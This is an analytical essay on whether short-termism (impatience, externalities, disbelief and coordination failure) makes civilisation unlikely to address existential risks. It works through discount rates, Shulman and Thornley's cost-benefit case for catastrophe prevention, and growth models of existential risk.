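# Does short-term thinking make civilisation unlikely to deal with existential risks?

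## What does the argument claim, and what would make it true?

Short-termism means giving near-term costs and benefits more weight than the decision-maker's own interests or duties justify. Writers in philosophy, economics and political science blame it for slow action on climate change, poor preparation for pandemics and neglected public works. The most serious charge concerns existential risks. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined these as risks of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term "global catastrophe" is broader and covers any event that kills a large part of humanity, whether or not civilisation later recovers. Jones, O’Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population. A plague that killed a third of the population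 would therefore be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt civilisation.

The charge is that civilisation will probably fail to deal with its existential risks because the people who decide attend to the near term. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Prevention costs money, effort or forgone profit now.
2. Its benefits come later, or go largely to people other than those who pay.
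3. The voters, politicians, investors and companies who decide respond mainly to near costs and gains of their own.
4. So society buys less prevention than would be worth having.
5. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody a second chance to learn from it.

Therefore civilisation is unlikely to deal with its existential risks.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, gives a recent version of the argument in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He argues that the marginal social benefit of effort spent on prevention exceeds the marginal private benefit to whoever makes that effort, or MSB(M) > MPB(M), where M is the effort. People stop paying for prevention when the private benefit no longer covers the cost, so they leave undone much prevention that would benefit society by more than it costs.

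The inequality supports the argument only as far as line 4. "Too little" means less than the ideal amount, which may still be enough. A town that ought to build a five-metre flood wall but builds a four-metre one has underinvested, yet it may never flood. The conclusion therefore also requires that the shortfall be large enough to leave most of the danger in place, a claim that people who make the argument often leave unstated.

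Line 5 partly does that, because it rules out the usual correction, which is learning from experience. Bostrom points out that human attitudes to risk come from long trial and error with dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics, all of which happen repeatedly and leave survivors. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry adds that nobody can observe a past extinction of their own species, so people would see no extinctions in their past whether the danger had been small or large.

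Line 5 is too strong, though, if it means "no learning at all", because people can learn from smaller disasters and near misses. Leigh lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings that preceded COVID, and then observes that many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. So there are warnings for at least some dangers, but we need evidence to judge how well people heed them.

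### What counts as dealing with a risk

Addressing a risk means lowering it substantially and in time, since eliminating it is too much to expect. The useful measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe over a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Cutting the rate to 0.01 per cent a year would lower the chance over a century to about 1 per cent, which would count as addressing the risk.

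In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18 per cent a year. Even if the world eliminated this risk completely after fifty years, the chance of a catastrophe before then would be nearly 9 per cent, which is why the definition needs the words "in time".

"Unlikely" here means that the chance of people lowering the risk in this way is below 50%. Someone can accept the argument without expecting the world to end. Ord gives humanity a five in six chance of getting through the century, and a person could agree with that estimate while expecting governments to do very little.

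It is also unclear whether the claim is about a typical risk or all of them together. Suppose there are five serious dangers and civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of addressing each. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of addressing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. So societies could usually cope with a risk and still be unlikely to cope with every one. The outcomes probably aren't independent, since the same governments would succeed or fail at each, but this holds even with a fair amount of correlation. A past success counts heavily against the claim about typical risks, but much less against the claim about all of them.

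### From Hume's meadow to existential risk

The psychological half of the argument is at least as old as David Hume's *Of the origin of government*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume held that whatever is close in space or time strikes the imagination more strongly, and so moves people more than its value warrants. He also noticed that the bias depends on when a person chooses. Someone considering an action twelve months away resolves on the greater good, whether that good will then be near or remote, but as the moment approaches, "a new inclination to the present good springs up" and the resolution weakens. Since people can foresee this weakness, they can accept restraints against it. The restraint Hume had in mind was government, which gives a few magistrates an immediate interest in upholding justice.

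In Hume's best-known example, two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail if he shirks, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others. Hume uses this to illustrate how people prefer the present to the remote. It also illustrates a separate problem, since a neighbour who valued next year's dry meadow as much as this year's leisure would still do best by leaving the work to the other 999.

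The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou came closer to separating the two. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he wrote that the human "telescopic faculty is defective", so that people see future pleasures on a diminished scale. Someone who discounts perfectly certain satisfactions by 5 per cent a year will work for a reward ten years away only if an hour's effort yields about 1.63 times (1.05¹⁰) as much as an hour's effort for a reward today. Pigou called this preference wholly irrational. He argued separately that because life is short, the fruits of long investments go to somebody else, perhaps an heir and perhaps a stranger about whom the investor "scarcely cares at all". That would hold back investment even among people who valued their own future pleasures as much as present ones.

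Pigou thought markets could partly bridge the gap. An investor who puts in £100 for fifty years at 5 per cent may be able to sell the title after one year for £105, and the buyer can do the same a year later. But he thought this device had limited use in practice, and none for a forest planted on one's own estate. It looks even less applicable to human survival, because nobody can sell a title to it. Pigou concluded that government is the trustee of unborn generations as well as of its present citizens.

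Time plays almost no part in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 article in *Science*. Each herdsman on a shared pasture gets nearly all the gain from adding an animal, which Hardin writes as +1, but bears only a fraction of the loss from overgrazing, written as −1, because the whole group shares it. So each adds animals until the pasture fails. Hardin's later encyclopaedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, limits this conclusion to an "unmanaged" commons. That concession matters because Hume's magistrates are a form of management.

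Bostrom held that there was no significant existential risk within human power to affect until the mid-twentieth century. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he argued that on many theories of value even a small reduction in such risk has enormous expected value. In 2002 he explained that few people had studied the subject because the technologies involved had only recently begun to be understood, the field was speculative and interdisciplinary, and people disliked thinking about something depressing. He hardly mentioned impatience. According to Leigh, Ord stressed that reducing existential risk combines the difficulties of global coordination with those of policy across generations. Hume's remedy is weak on both counts because no magistrate has authority over the world's states, and the magistrates within each state have immediate interests of their own.

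### Four causes under one name

What people call short-termism is at least four different things.

**Impatience** is valuing a benefit less because it comes later. Economists measure discounting with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future benefit counts for less than the same benefit today. At 5 per cent, £1,000 due in ten years counts as about £614 now, and £1,000 due in a century counts as less than £8. The rate can reflect more than impatience, because people also discount benefits that may never arrive, or that they expect to need less when they are richer. The discounting that remains without those reasons is called pure time preference. Discounting lives can quickly give strange results. Leigh notes that at 5 per cent, Christopher Columbus counts for more than all 8 billion people now alive.

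An **externality** is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who acts. Suppose an extra cow on Hardin's pasture earns its owner £100 and does £150 of damage to the grazing, shared equally among a hundred herdsmen, including him. He bears £1.50 of the damage and gains £98.50 overall, while the group as a whole loses £50, and all of this can happen in a single season.

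Prevention is often a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a network for detecting new diseases costs $10 billion and is worth $3 billion to each of ten countries. Together they gain $20 billion after paying for the network, but any country that builds it alone loses $7 billion, so each waits for the others. Jones and colleagues count people not yet born among the beneficiaries who pay nothing and have no say, and expect the market to fail.

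With **disbelief**, the decision-maker would act if convinced of the danger, but is not convinced. Sometimes that is reasonable rather than short-sighted. The political theorist Simon Caney, in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, recalls that people used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators for decades before anyone discovered, in the 1970s, that the chemicals eroded the ozone layer. Disbelief can also be convenient. Hardin thought that natural selection favours denial, because the individual benefits from denying a truth while society suffers for it. If he is right, externalities lead to disbelief, because people who will not bear the consequences of being wrong have little reason to check.

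Lastly, there is the **inability to commit or coordinate**. People have a commitment problem when they cannot bind their successors, or themselves later, to keep a promise made now. Caney's example is President Obama's executive orders on climate, which the next president could reverse. Other governments may refuse to match a policy they expect to lapse, so the difficulty of making lasting promises also hinders agreement between countries. Rivals have a related problem, in that each would accept restraint if the others did, but none can be sure that the others will. Models of technological racing describe this situation.

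The boundary between externalities and coordination failures is blurry. Ten countries would build their disease network if they could sign an enforceable treaty, so the externality among them persists only because they cannot bind each other. Such a treaty is impossible with future generations because they do not yet exist to sign it.

John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, divide the sources of political short-termism differently, according to what stops political actors from acting for the long term. Epistemic causes are missing or misread information, which can stop even a well-motivated actor. They suggest, for example, that decision-makers facing the new coronavirus may have assumed it resembled SARS and MERS instead of working from its own measured properties. Motivational causes lead even a well-informed actor to discount the future wrongly. Institutional causes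 take away the means to act, or make actors less informed or less motivated. John and MacAskill use this division to sort reforms, from research bodies inside government to a legislative chamber for future generations.

Epistemic causes correspond roughly to disbelief. The motivational heading covers both impatience and partiality towards oneself, one's family and one's contemporaries. These are distinct, because a perfectly patient person can still be thoroughly partial. Elections, which John and MacAskill list as institutional, do not fit neatly either. When asked in 1981 about the long-term funding of Social Security, David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, reportedly saw no reason to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in 2010". This is better described as an externality than as impatience, because the burden of reform would fall on Stockman's side while a successor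 would benefit.

### A two-year test

One way to tell the causes apart is to imagine that the danger is only two years away. Impatience should then make little difference. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a benefit two years away keeps 91 per cent of its value. Even at 20 per cent it keeps 69 per cent, so a measure that returns ten times its cost is still worth nearly seven times its cost. A society that fails to prevent distant dangers because it is impatient should therefore deal with this one, but a society held back by an externality or rivalry may not.

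| Cause | Main heading in John and MacAskill | Likely response to a danger due within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | Motivational | Society acts |
| Externality | Motivational, institutional | Neglect persists where the harm falls on others |
| Disbelief | Epistemic | Action waits on convincing evidence |
| Inability to commit or coordinate | Institutional | Successors matter less; rivals still block one another |

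The test gives stronger evidence against impatience than for it. If people fail to act on a near danger that they believe in, impatience is probably not the reason. If they do act, several explanations remain, because a near danger also threatens the people deciding, and the evidence for it is usually clearer. Preparation for a pandemic had been meagre for years before COVID, but Leigh cites an estimate that once the virus had arrived, it made sense to spend around 4 per cent of GDP to limit deaths. The threat had become immediate, visible and personal at the same time, so willingness to spend at that stage doesn't show which of the three had been missing before.

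Jones and colleagues distinguish emerging risks, which will grow with technologies still in development, from ongoing ones such as nuclear war and pandemics, which could strike in any given year. Lowering the yearly chance of an ongoing catastrophic threat makes people safer this year as well as in the distant future. Much of the benefit is therefore immediate, so impatience explains less of the neglect of ongoing risks.

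The Australian Treasury lecture reports 2025 estimates by the economist Charles Jones of how much it is worth spending to reduce existential risk from AI. In some of his calibrations, spending 1 per cent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing, and in his baseline selfish calibration the figure is above 8 per cent. These estimates rest on contestable guesses about how large the danger is and how far money can reduce it. But if they are even roughly right, societies can't be spending so little only because future generations have no say, since people now alive would be neglecting their own survival.

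## How much prevention would an impatient society buy?

If people now alive would gain by spending more on their own survival, impatience could still explain why they don't, because the bill comes first and the safety later. How much it can explain depends on the discount rate. Economists usually build that rate from a formula they owe to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who wrote about optimal saving in 1928:

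r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate on money, ρ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how fast an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. An extra pound matters half as much to someone twice as rich when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2. The product ηg discounts future money because the people who receive it will probably need it less, not because of impatience. If ρ is 2 per cent, η is 1.5 and g is 2 per cent, r is 5 per cent.

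A $1 trillion loss certain to occur in 100 years counts as $370 billion today at a discount rate of 1 per cent, $52 billion at 3 per cent and $7.6 billion at 5 per cent. A government that discounts at 5 per cent should therefore turn down an $8 billion scheme that would prevent the whole loss.

The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about these terms after Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government. In the 2007 book version, Stern set ρ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and growth at about 1.3 per cent, for a discount rate of about 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus preferred a ρ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2, which at 2 per cent growth gives 5.5 per cent. The trillion-dollar loss counts as $249 billion at Stern's rate and $4.7 billion at Nordhaus's, a fifty-fold difference. Stern called for deep cuts in emissions at once, while Nordhaus favoured modest cuts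 that tighten over time and attributed most of the difference between their recommendations to the discount rate.

Nordhaus based his discounting on the returns that investors actually earn. Stern thought it wrong to count people for less because they are born later, and he included his 0.1 per cent only to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive to benefit. Better data could narrow their disagreement about growth, and property markets provide some evidence of how investors value the very distant future, but data can't settle whether a government ought to copy its citizens' impatience.

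The discount rate, r, matters less for existential risks than for a loss a century away, partly because an existential catastrophe could happen in any year. Suppose a loss of $1 trillion can happen only once and has a yearly chance, h, of 0.18 per cent, which is Ord's one in six spread evenly over a century. The expected loss in today's money is then h/(r + h) trillion dollars.

| Discount rate | Certain loss of $1 trillion in 100 years | Loss of $1 trillion with a 0.18% chance each year |
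|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 billion | $153 billion |
| 3% | $52 billion | $57 billion |
| 5% | $7.6 billion | $35 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 per cent cuts the present value of the certain loss by a factor of 49, but that of the yearly danger by a factor of only 4.4, because much of that danger falls within the next few decades.

As people get richer, an extra pound means less to them, but their lives matter no less, and they generally pay more to avoid dying. So the growth term, ηg, which makes up 3 of the 5 percentage points in the example above, is a poor reason for discounting future lives.

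### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would pay for

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether preventing catastrophes passes the cost-benefit test that US agencies already apply to transport and environmental rules. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than a tenth of the world's population.

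They estimate the danger mainly from Ord's figures for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 17 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 per cent a decade. An event that kills 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people kills at least five in nine, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the decade is about 1.03 per cent. Allowing for people who die of something else first lowers this to roughly 1 per cent, about ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

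To put a price on that risk, the agencies use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. Economists infer such figures from surveys, sales of bike helmets and smoke alarms, and the extra wages people demand for risky jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

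Shulman and Thornley then estimate that a ten-year package would cost less than $400 billion. The items they list add up to about $320 billion. More than nine-tenths of that would be spent on pathogens, mainly on protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, and a national network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. They allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their calculation.

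They claim that the package would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. This is a judgement that no trial or model supports. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match ours as far as anyone can tell, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If so, the package would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each.

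They discount that benefit at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate that US regulators use, and assume that the whole cost falls at the start of the decade and the whole benefit at the end. The benefit is still $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share, $517 billion, exceeds the cost. With the inputs that Shulman and Thornley think more realistic (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

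With the cautious inputs, a society would have to discount the future at more than about 12 per cent a year for the package's costs to outweigh its benefits. With the preferred inputs, the threshold is about 39 per cent, higher than the average of 33 per cent that laboratory experiments find for individuals.

### The same sum with a tenth of the risk

The weak point is the 17 per cent figure, which rests on one philosopher's judgements from 2020. For AI, he guessed that there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and, if it arrives, a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley expect such AI sooner, which would move more of the danger into the next few decades. They also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sun. Some researchers doubt that the climate would respond so severely,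 and Shulman puts the risk of such a nuclear winter lower than the estimate he and Thornley cite. Excluding nuclear war lowers the total from 17 to about 13 per cent.

If all of Ord's figures are ten times too high, the risk is about 1.8 per cent a century, or 0.18 per cent a decade. An American's chance of dying in a catastrophe would then be about the same as the chance of dying in a car accident, a danger on which governments spend a great deal. The verdict on the package depends on how much of the danger it removes. In the original sum, the cautious estimate removes about 5 per cent of the decade's risk and the preferred one about 27 per cent. Keeping those shares fixed gives:

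| Inputs | Benefit at Ord's risks | Benefit per dollar | Benefit at a tenth of the risks | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 | $65 billion | 0.16 |
| Preferred: $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | 20 | $805 billion | 2.0 |

At the lower risks, the package is worth its cost on the preferred values but not on the cautious ones. To break even, it would have to remove about a seventh of the danger on the preferred values, or a third on the cautious ones. Shulman and Thornley's case is therefore less secure than their remark that the risks need only "exceed some low value" suggests, because it needs either moderately high risks or moderately effective measures.

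But the case for most of the package doesn't depend on Ord's figures. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, a 1 per cent chance each year, so reducing that chance by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion. This argument relies on a disaster that has happened rather than a forecast of something unprecedented, but the margin is thin because the measures must remove nearly a fifth of the risk to pay for themselves. Shulman and Thornley think this is easily achievable, but they don't test it.

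### If it pays, why does nobody buy it?

If prevention pays for itself within the lifetimes of current taxpayers, at a 7 per cent discount rate, then neither impatience nor indifference to people not yet born is the main reason for neglecting it. Even a selfish and fairly impatient electorate would want the pandemic measures. Yet in 2022, when COVID had killed about a million people in the United States, Congress dropped $2.7 billion in proposed funding for pandemic prevention as it turned the Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act.

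Shulman and Thornley's own explanation is that most people find a global catastrophe hard to imagine, and that few have an interest in working for a safer world, even though many would benefit from one. A campaigner bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit, which is the same free-rider problem that Hume's thousand neighbours faced. Within one country, a government can solve it by taxing everyone and building what is needed. When a government doesn't, the reason is probably what officials believe or what they personally stand to gain.

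No such authority exists between countries. On the cautious inputs, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans, so a measure that did this for $1 trillion would cost too much for the United States alone. It would be well worth the cost to a group of countries that shared it. Underinvestment in prevention can therefore result from countries failing to share costs, even when it looks like unwillingness to pay for the future.

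Some safeguards do depend on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a refuge where a relatively small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save almost nobody now alive, so selfish voters would not fund it at any discount rate. But a little generosity could be enough. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would pay for extensive refuges.

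They also claim that a government that funded every measure that passed an ordinary cost-benefit test would lower existential risk almost as much as one devoted to the long-term future. They argue that the best measures pass the test anyway, and that each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

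Even so, "almost as much" may not be enough, and a society could stop underspending by its own standards without having dealt with the danger. Shulman and Thornley's package would leave 73 per cent of the decade's risk in place on their preferred estimate, and about 95 per cent on the cautious one. Other measures would pass the test too, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk would remain if a government bought them all.

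### When danger makes people less patient

So far the discount rate has stayed fixed while the danger varied. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that belief in a greater danger raises the discount rate, because people who expect the world to end have less reason to save for the future. A higher discount rate weakens the case for every investment that pays off later, including prevention.

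Their derivation begins with a selfish individual who has no other reason to discount. Each year humanity goes extinct with probability M. If it doesn't, the individual dies of something else with probability m. The chance of being alive t years from now is (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ, so expected lifetime utility is

EU = Σ (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ u(cₜ)

where u(cₜ) is the utility of what the individual consumes in year t. Every extra year of waiting multiplies the value of a benefit by (1 − m)(1 − M), which for small risks is about 1 − (m + M). The discount rate is therefore roughly m + M. Someone with a 1 per cent yearly chance of dying and a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of perishing with everyone else discounts at about 1.2 per cent. It makes no difference to a selfish person which of the two comes first.

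A family that cares equally about all its members is in another position, because births replace deaths. If b is the birth rate, the family grows each year by a factor of (1 + b)(1 − m), which Growiec and Prettner write as 1 + n. Its members enjoy year t only if extinction has not happened by then, and the chance of that is (1 − M)ᵗ. So the family's expected utility is

EV = Σ (1 − M)ᵗ(1 + n)ᵗ u(cₜ)

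and its discount rate is roughly m + M − b. When births exactly offset deaths, n is zero and the rate is simply M. Having children insures the family against individual deaths, but no number of children insures it against extinction, which kills them all at once. Growiec and Prettner reach the same long-run rate for a planner who cares about everyone. They also consider a gene's "interests", on which a child carries only about half of a parent's genes. Births then offset only part of m, and M still counts in full.

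The algebra is sound, but "greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it" follows only for some kinds of prevention. Take a society with a pure time preference of 2 per cent and constant well-being. If its yearly extinction risk is M, its whole future is worth 1/(0.02 + M) years of present well-being. At a risk of 0.2 per cent that is about 45 years, and at 10 per cent only about 8. The gains from lowering the risk permanently are then, in the same units:

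| Yearly extinction risk | Gain from lowering it by 0.1 percentage points | Gain from halving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 2% | 0.6 years | 8.3 years |
| 10% | 0.07 years | 6.0 years |

The paradox holds throughout the middle column, where a measure that removes a fixed amount of risk is worth less in a more dangerous world because something else will probably kill everyone anyway. In the right-hand column, where the measure halves the risk, prevention becomes more valuable as the yearly risk rises to about 2.8 per cent, and less valuable above that. Many real measures are closer to halving a risk than to removing a fixed amount. A better vaccine, for instance, does more good when pandemics are more common.

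Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their paradox. If people believe that a measure will succeed in lowering the risk, they can approve it and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time. This exception covers many measures, since nobody would propose one that they expected to fail. The paradox still applies to slow work against one danger when another may strike first. For example, someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within twenty years has less reason to pay for a sea wall that will be useful in fifty.

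The paradox is also a poor explanation of present neglect. Growiec and Prettner observe that politicians behave as though M were about zero, and people who believe M is about zero can't be discounting the future because of it. At most, the mechanism predicts what would happen if they changed their minds. The paper is purely theoretical and offers no evidence that people who come to fear extinction save less. The effect would be small in any case if Ord's estimate is right, because adding 0.18 percentage points to the discount rate lowers the value of a benefit thirty years away by only about 5 per cent.

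### When wealth buys safety

Another line of work considers how extra consumption becomes less valuable as a society grows richer. A society with little food has good reason to accept a dangerous technology that will feed it. Once it has plenty, it gains less from consuming more and would lose a better life in a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argued that existential risk might therefore rise and then fall as the economy grows. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality, and some have proposed another for pollution.

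Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the argument around a planner who discounts the future at any chosen rate. Technology A grows steadily and sets the most that society could consume. The planner chooses the share x to consume and gives up the rest for safety, whether by paying for disease monitoring or by banning risky production methods. Actual consumption is C = Ax. The hazard rate is

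h = k Aᵅ xᵝ

where k is a constant, α measures how much more dangerous better technology is, and β measures how strongly the hazard responds to restraint. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving the consumed share cuts it to a quarter.

The planner should give up consumption until the next sacrifice costs as much utility as it saves. If v is the value of civilisation's future, that point comes when

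C¹⁻ᑫ = βhv, with q standing for the η in Ramsey's formula.

The left side is the utility lost by giving up a small percentage of consumption, and the right side is the expected loss avoided by doing so. When η is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer. Since v also rises towards a ceiling, the hazard has to fall to keep the two sides equal. If η is 1.5 and v is near its ceiling, society halves the hazard each time its consumption quadruples. Early on, when people are poor, the left side exceeds the right even if society spends nothing on safety, so society consumes everything and the hazard climbs with technology.

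Impatience enters the model only through v. A planner who discounts more heavily values the future less, and so starts prevention later and does less of it. In the long run, with α at 1, β at 2 and η at 1.5, doubling pure time preference raises the hazard at each level of technology by about three-quarters. That is a serious increase, but the hazard still falls towards zero. Permanently raising the level of technology and making the planner more patient have broadly comparable effects on the hazard.

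Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative simulation uses a pure time preference of 2 per cent and growth of 2 per cent. If the first year stands for 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, the risk of existential catastrophe today is about 0.1 per cent a year. It peaks just below 0.2 per cent about twenty-five years from now. In this simulation, civilisation has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely from today.

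This chance of survival is better than even, which counts against the claim that impatience by itself makes failure likely. But it is hardly reassuring, since even a planner who makes no mistakes accepts about a one in three chance of catastrophe. The hazard in the simulation also falls slowly, by only 0.4 per cent a year in the long run, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make a clear picture, and none of these numbers is a forecast.

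### What the hopeful result needs

The result depends on η being greater than 1. If η is 1 or less, utility rises without limit as consumption grows, so the planner keeps accepting danger in exchange for more consumption. The hazard then levels off or falls too slowly, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several macroeconomic studies that support values above 1, which makes this assumption the firmer part of their case.

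Safety must also be affordable, meaning that a society would become safer if it froze its consumption and put all the gains from new technology into safety. In the model, this is true when β exceeds α. Otherwise, survival requires consumption to shrink towards nothing. Aschenbrenner had already warned that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if a larger economy is much more dangerous and the returns to research diminish quickly.

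The assumption that policy is optimal is much harder to defend, and the paper's own calibration suggests that policy may be far from optimal. Using Shulman and Thornley's claim that $400 billion would remove at least 5 per cent of the decade's risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that β is above 86, whereas their simulation sets it at 2. They use the figure only to argue that extra spending brings diminishing returns. But if it is anywhere near right, safety is now extremely cheap, and a planner with the preferences they assume would have begun buying it long ago. Today's planner is right to spend nothing on safety in the simulation, but spending so little would be a large mistake if β is above 86.

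Without that assumption, growth can do harm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is technology multiplied by a policy factor that declines on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. Speeding up technology then makes it advance faster than the safeguards, and the chance of long-term survival drops from positive to zero. With optimal policy, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, partly because society spends less time at each dangerous stage. That result also assumes that protective technologies advance along with risky ones, so it is a poor guide to the effect of speeding up a single risky technology.

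The effect of faster growth on risk also depends on whether danger comes from possessing a technology or from developing it. If each new invention carries its own chance of disaster, a society that stopped inventing would be safe, and one that invented faster would take the same chances sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth could raise or lower this kind of risk. They are somewhat more confident in a newer version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), where they conclude that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

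### Can both mechanisms work at once?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner weights each future year by the chance that civilisation survives until then. The effective discount rate on well-being is therefore ρ + h, the rate of impatience plus the hazard rate, which is Growiec and Prettner's result with impatience added. In the simulation, the rise in the hazard rate from 0.1 to nearly 0.2 per cent adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to a discount rate of 2 per cent, and the effect of growing wealth far outweighs this.

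The balance changes when the perceived danger is as large as ordinary impatience. A person who sees a 20 per cent chance of extinction within five years perceives a yearly risk of about 4.4 per cent, more than double the planner's pure time preference. For that person, a programme that will make the world slightly safer in 2060 loses most of its appeal, but one that could halve the risk next year is worth a great deal. Fear that catastrophe is near therefore changes which measures people should want, and it weakens support for prevention as a whole only if they think nothing quick will work.

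Wealth makes people willing to pay for safety only if they know what they are paying to avoid. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that the general prediction that societies give safety more weight over time seems consistent with the data. But familiar dangers such as accidents and illness may be a poor guide to extinction, which nobody has lived through. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner make the Kuznets curve conditional on no force, such as a lack of coordination, getting in the way. They add that if developers fix the goals of a transformative AI before anyone realises that growth is raising the danger, the correction may never come.

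According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument that the present danger is temporary, but objects that the 2020 model makes consumption the source of the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model escapes this criticism because its risk comes from technology and policy together. But that model has a single planner, while real weapons programmes have several. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter pointed out that fear of conquest can lead states to fund war and dangerous technology, however rich they become. A rich country may therefore value its safety more than a poor one does and still buy a weapon that makes everyone less safe.

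## Do people ignore or deny distant dangers?

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model knows how dangerous the world is and weighs that danger consistently from year to year. Real people may do neither. Psychologists and economists have suggested that people overvalue the present, barely notice the size of a disaster, can worry about only so much at once, and push frightening facts out of mind. The evidence for these ideas varies widely in quality.

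### The pull of today

Present bias is an extra preference for immediate rewards, on top of ordinary impatience. Someone has it if they prefer $100 today to $110 in a week, but prefer $110 in 53 weeks to $100 in 52. Both choices offer $10 for waiting a week, so a person who discounted every week at the same rate would choose the same way each time.

Economists usually model this with two numbers, β and δ. A reward worth u that arrives t weeks from now is valued today at βδᵗu, while an immediate reward is valued in full. Ordinary impatience lowers δ, and present bias lowers β, which is 1 for someone without present bias. If δ is close to 1 and β is 0.8, $110 next week is valued at about $88, so the person takes $100 now instead. If both payments are delayed by a year, β reduces them equally and the person chooses the $110.

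Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and corrected for selective reporting. They estimated β at 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). So the average participant would want about $107 next week instead of $100 today, and would wait for the $110. For other rewards, such as food, the later portion would have to be a third larger.

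An earlier review, *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021), covered 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide rewards or tasks between two dates. It also found present bias on average, but results varied widely between studies and the bias was modestly over-reported. *Temptation* (2024) interprets those results as showing no bias for money and a β between 0.90 and 0.99 for tasks that take effort.

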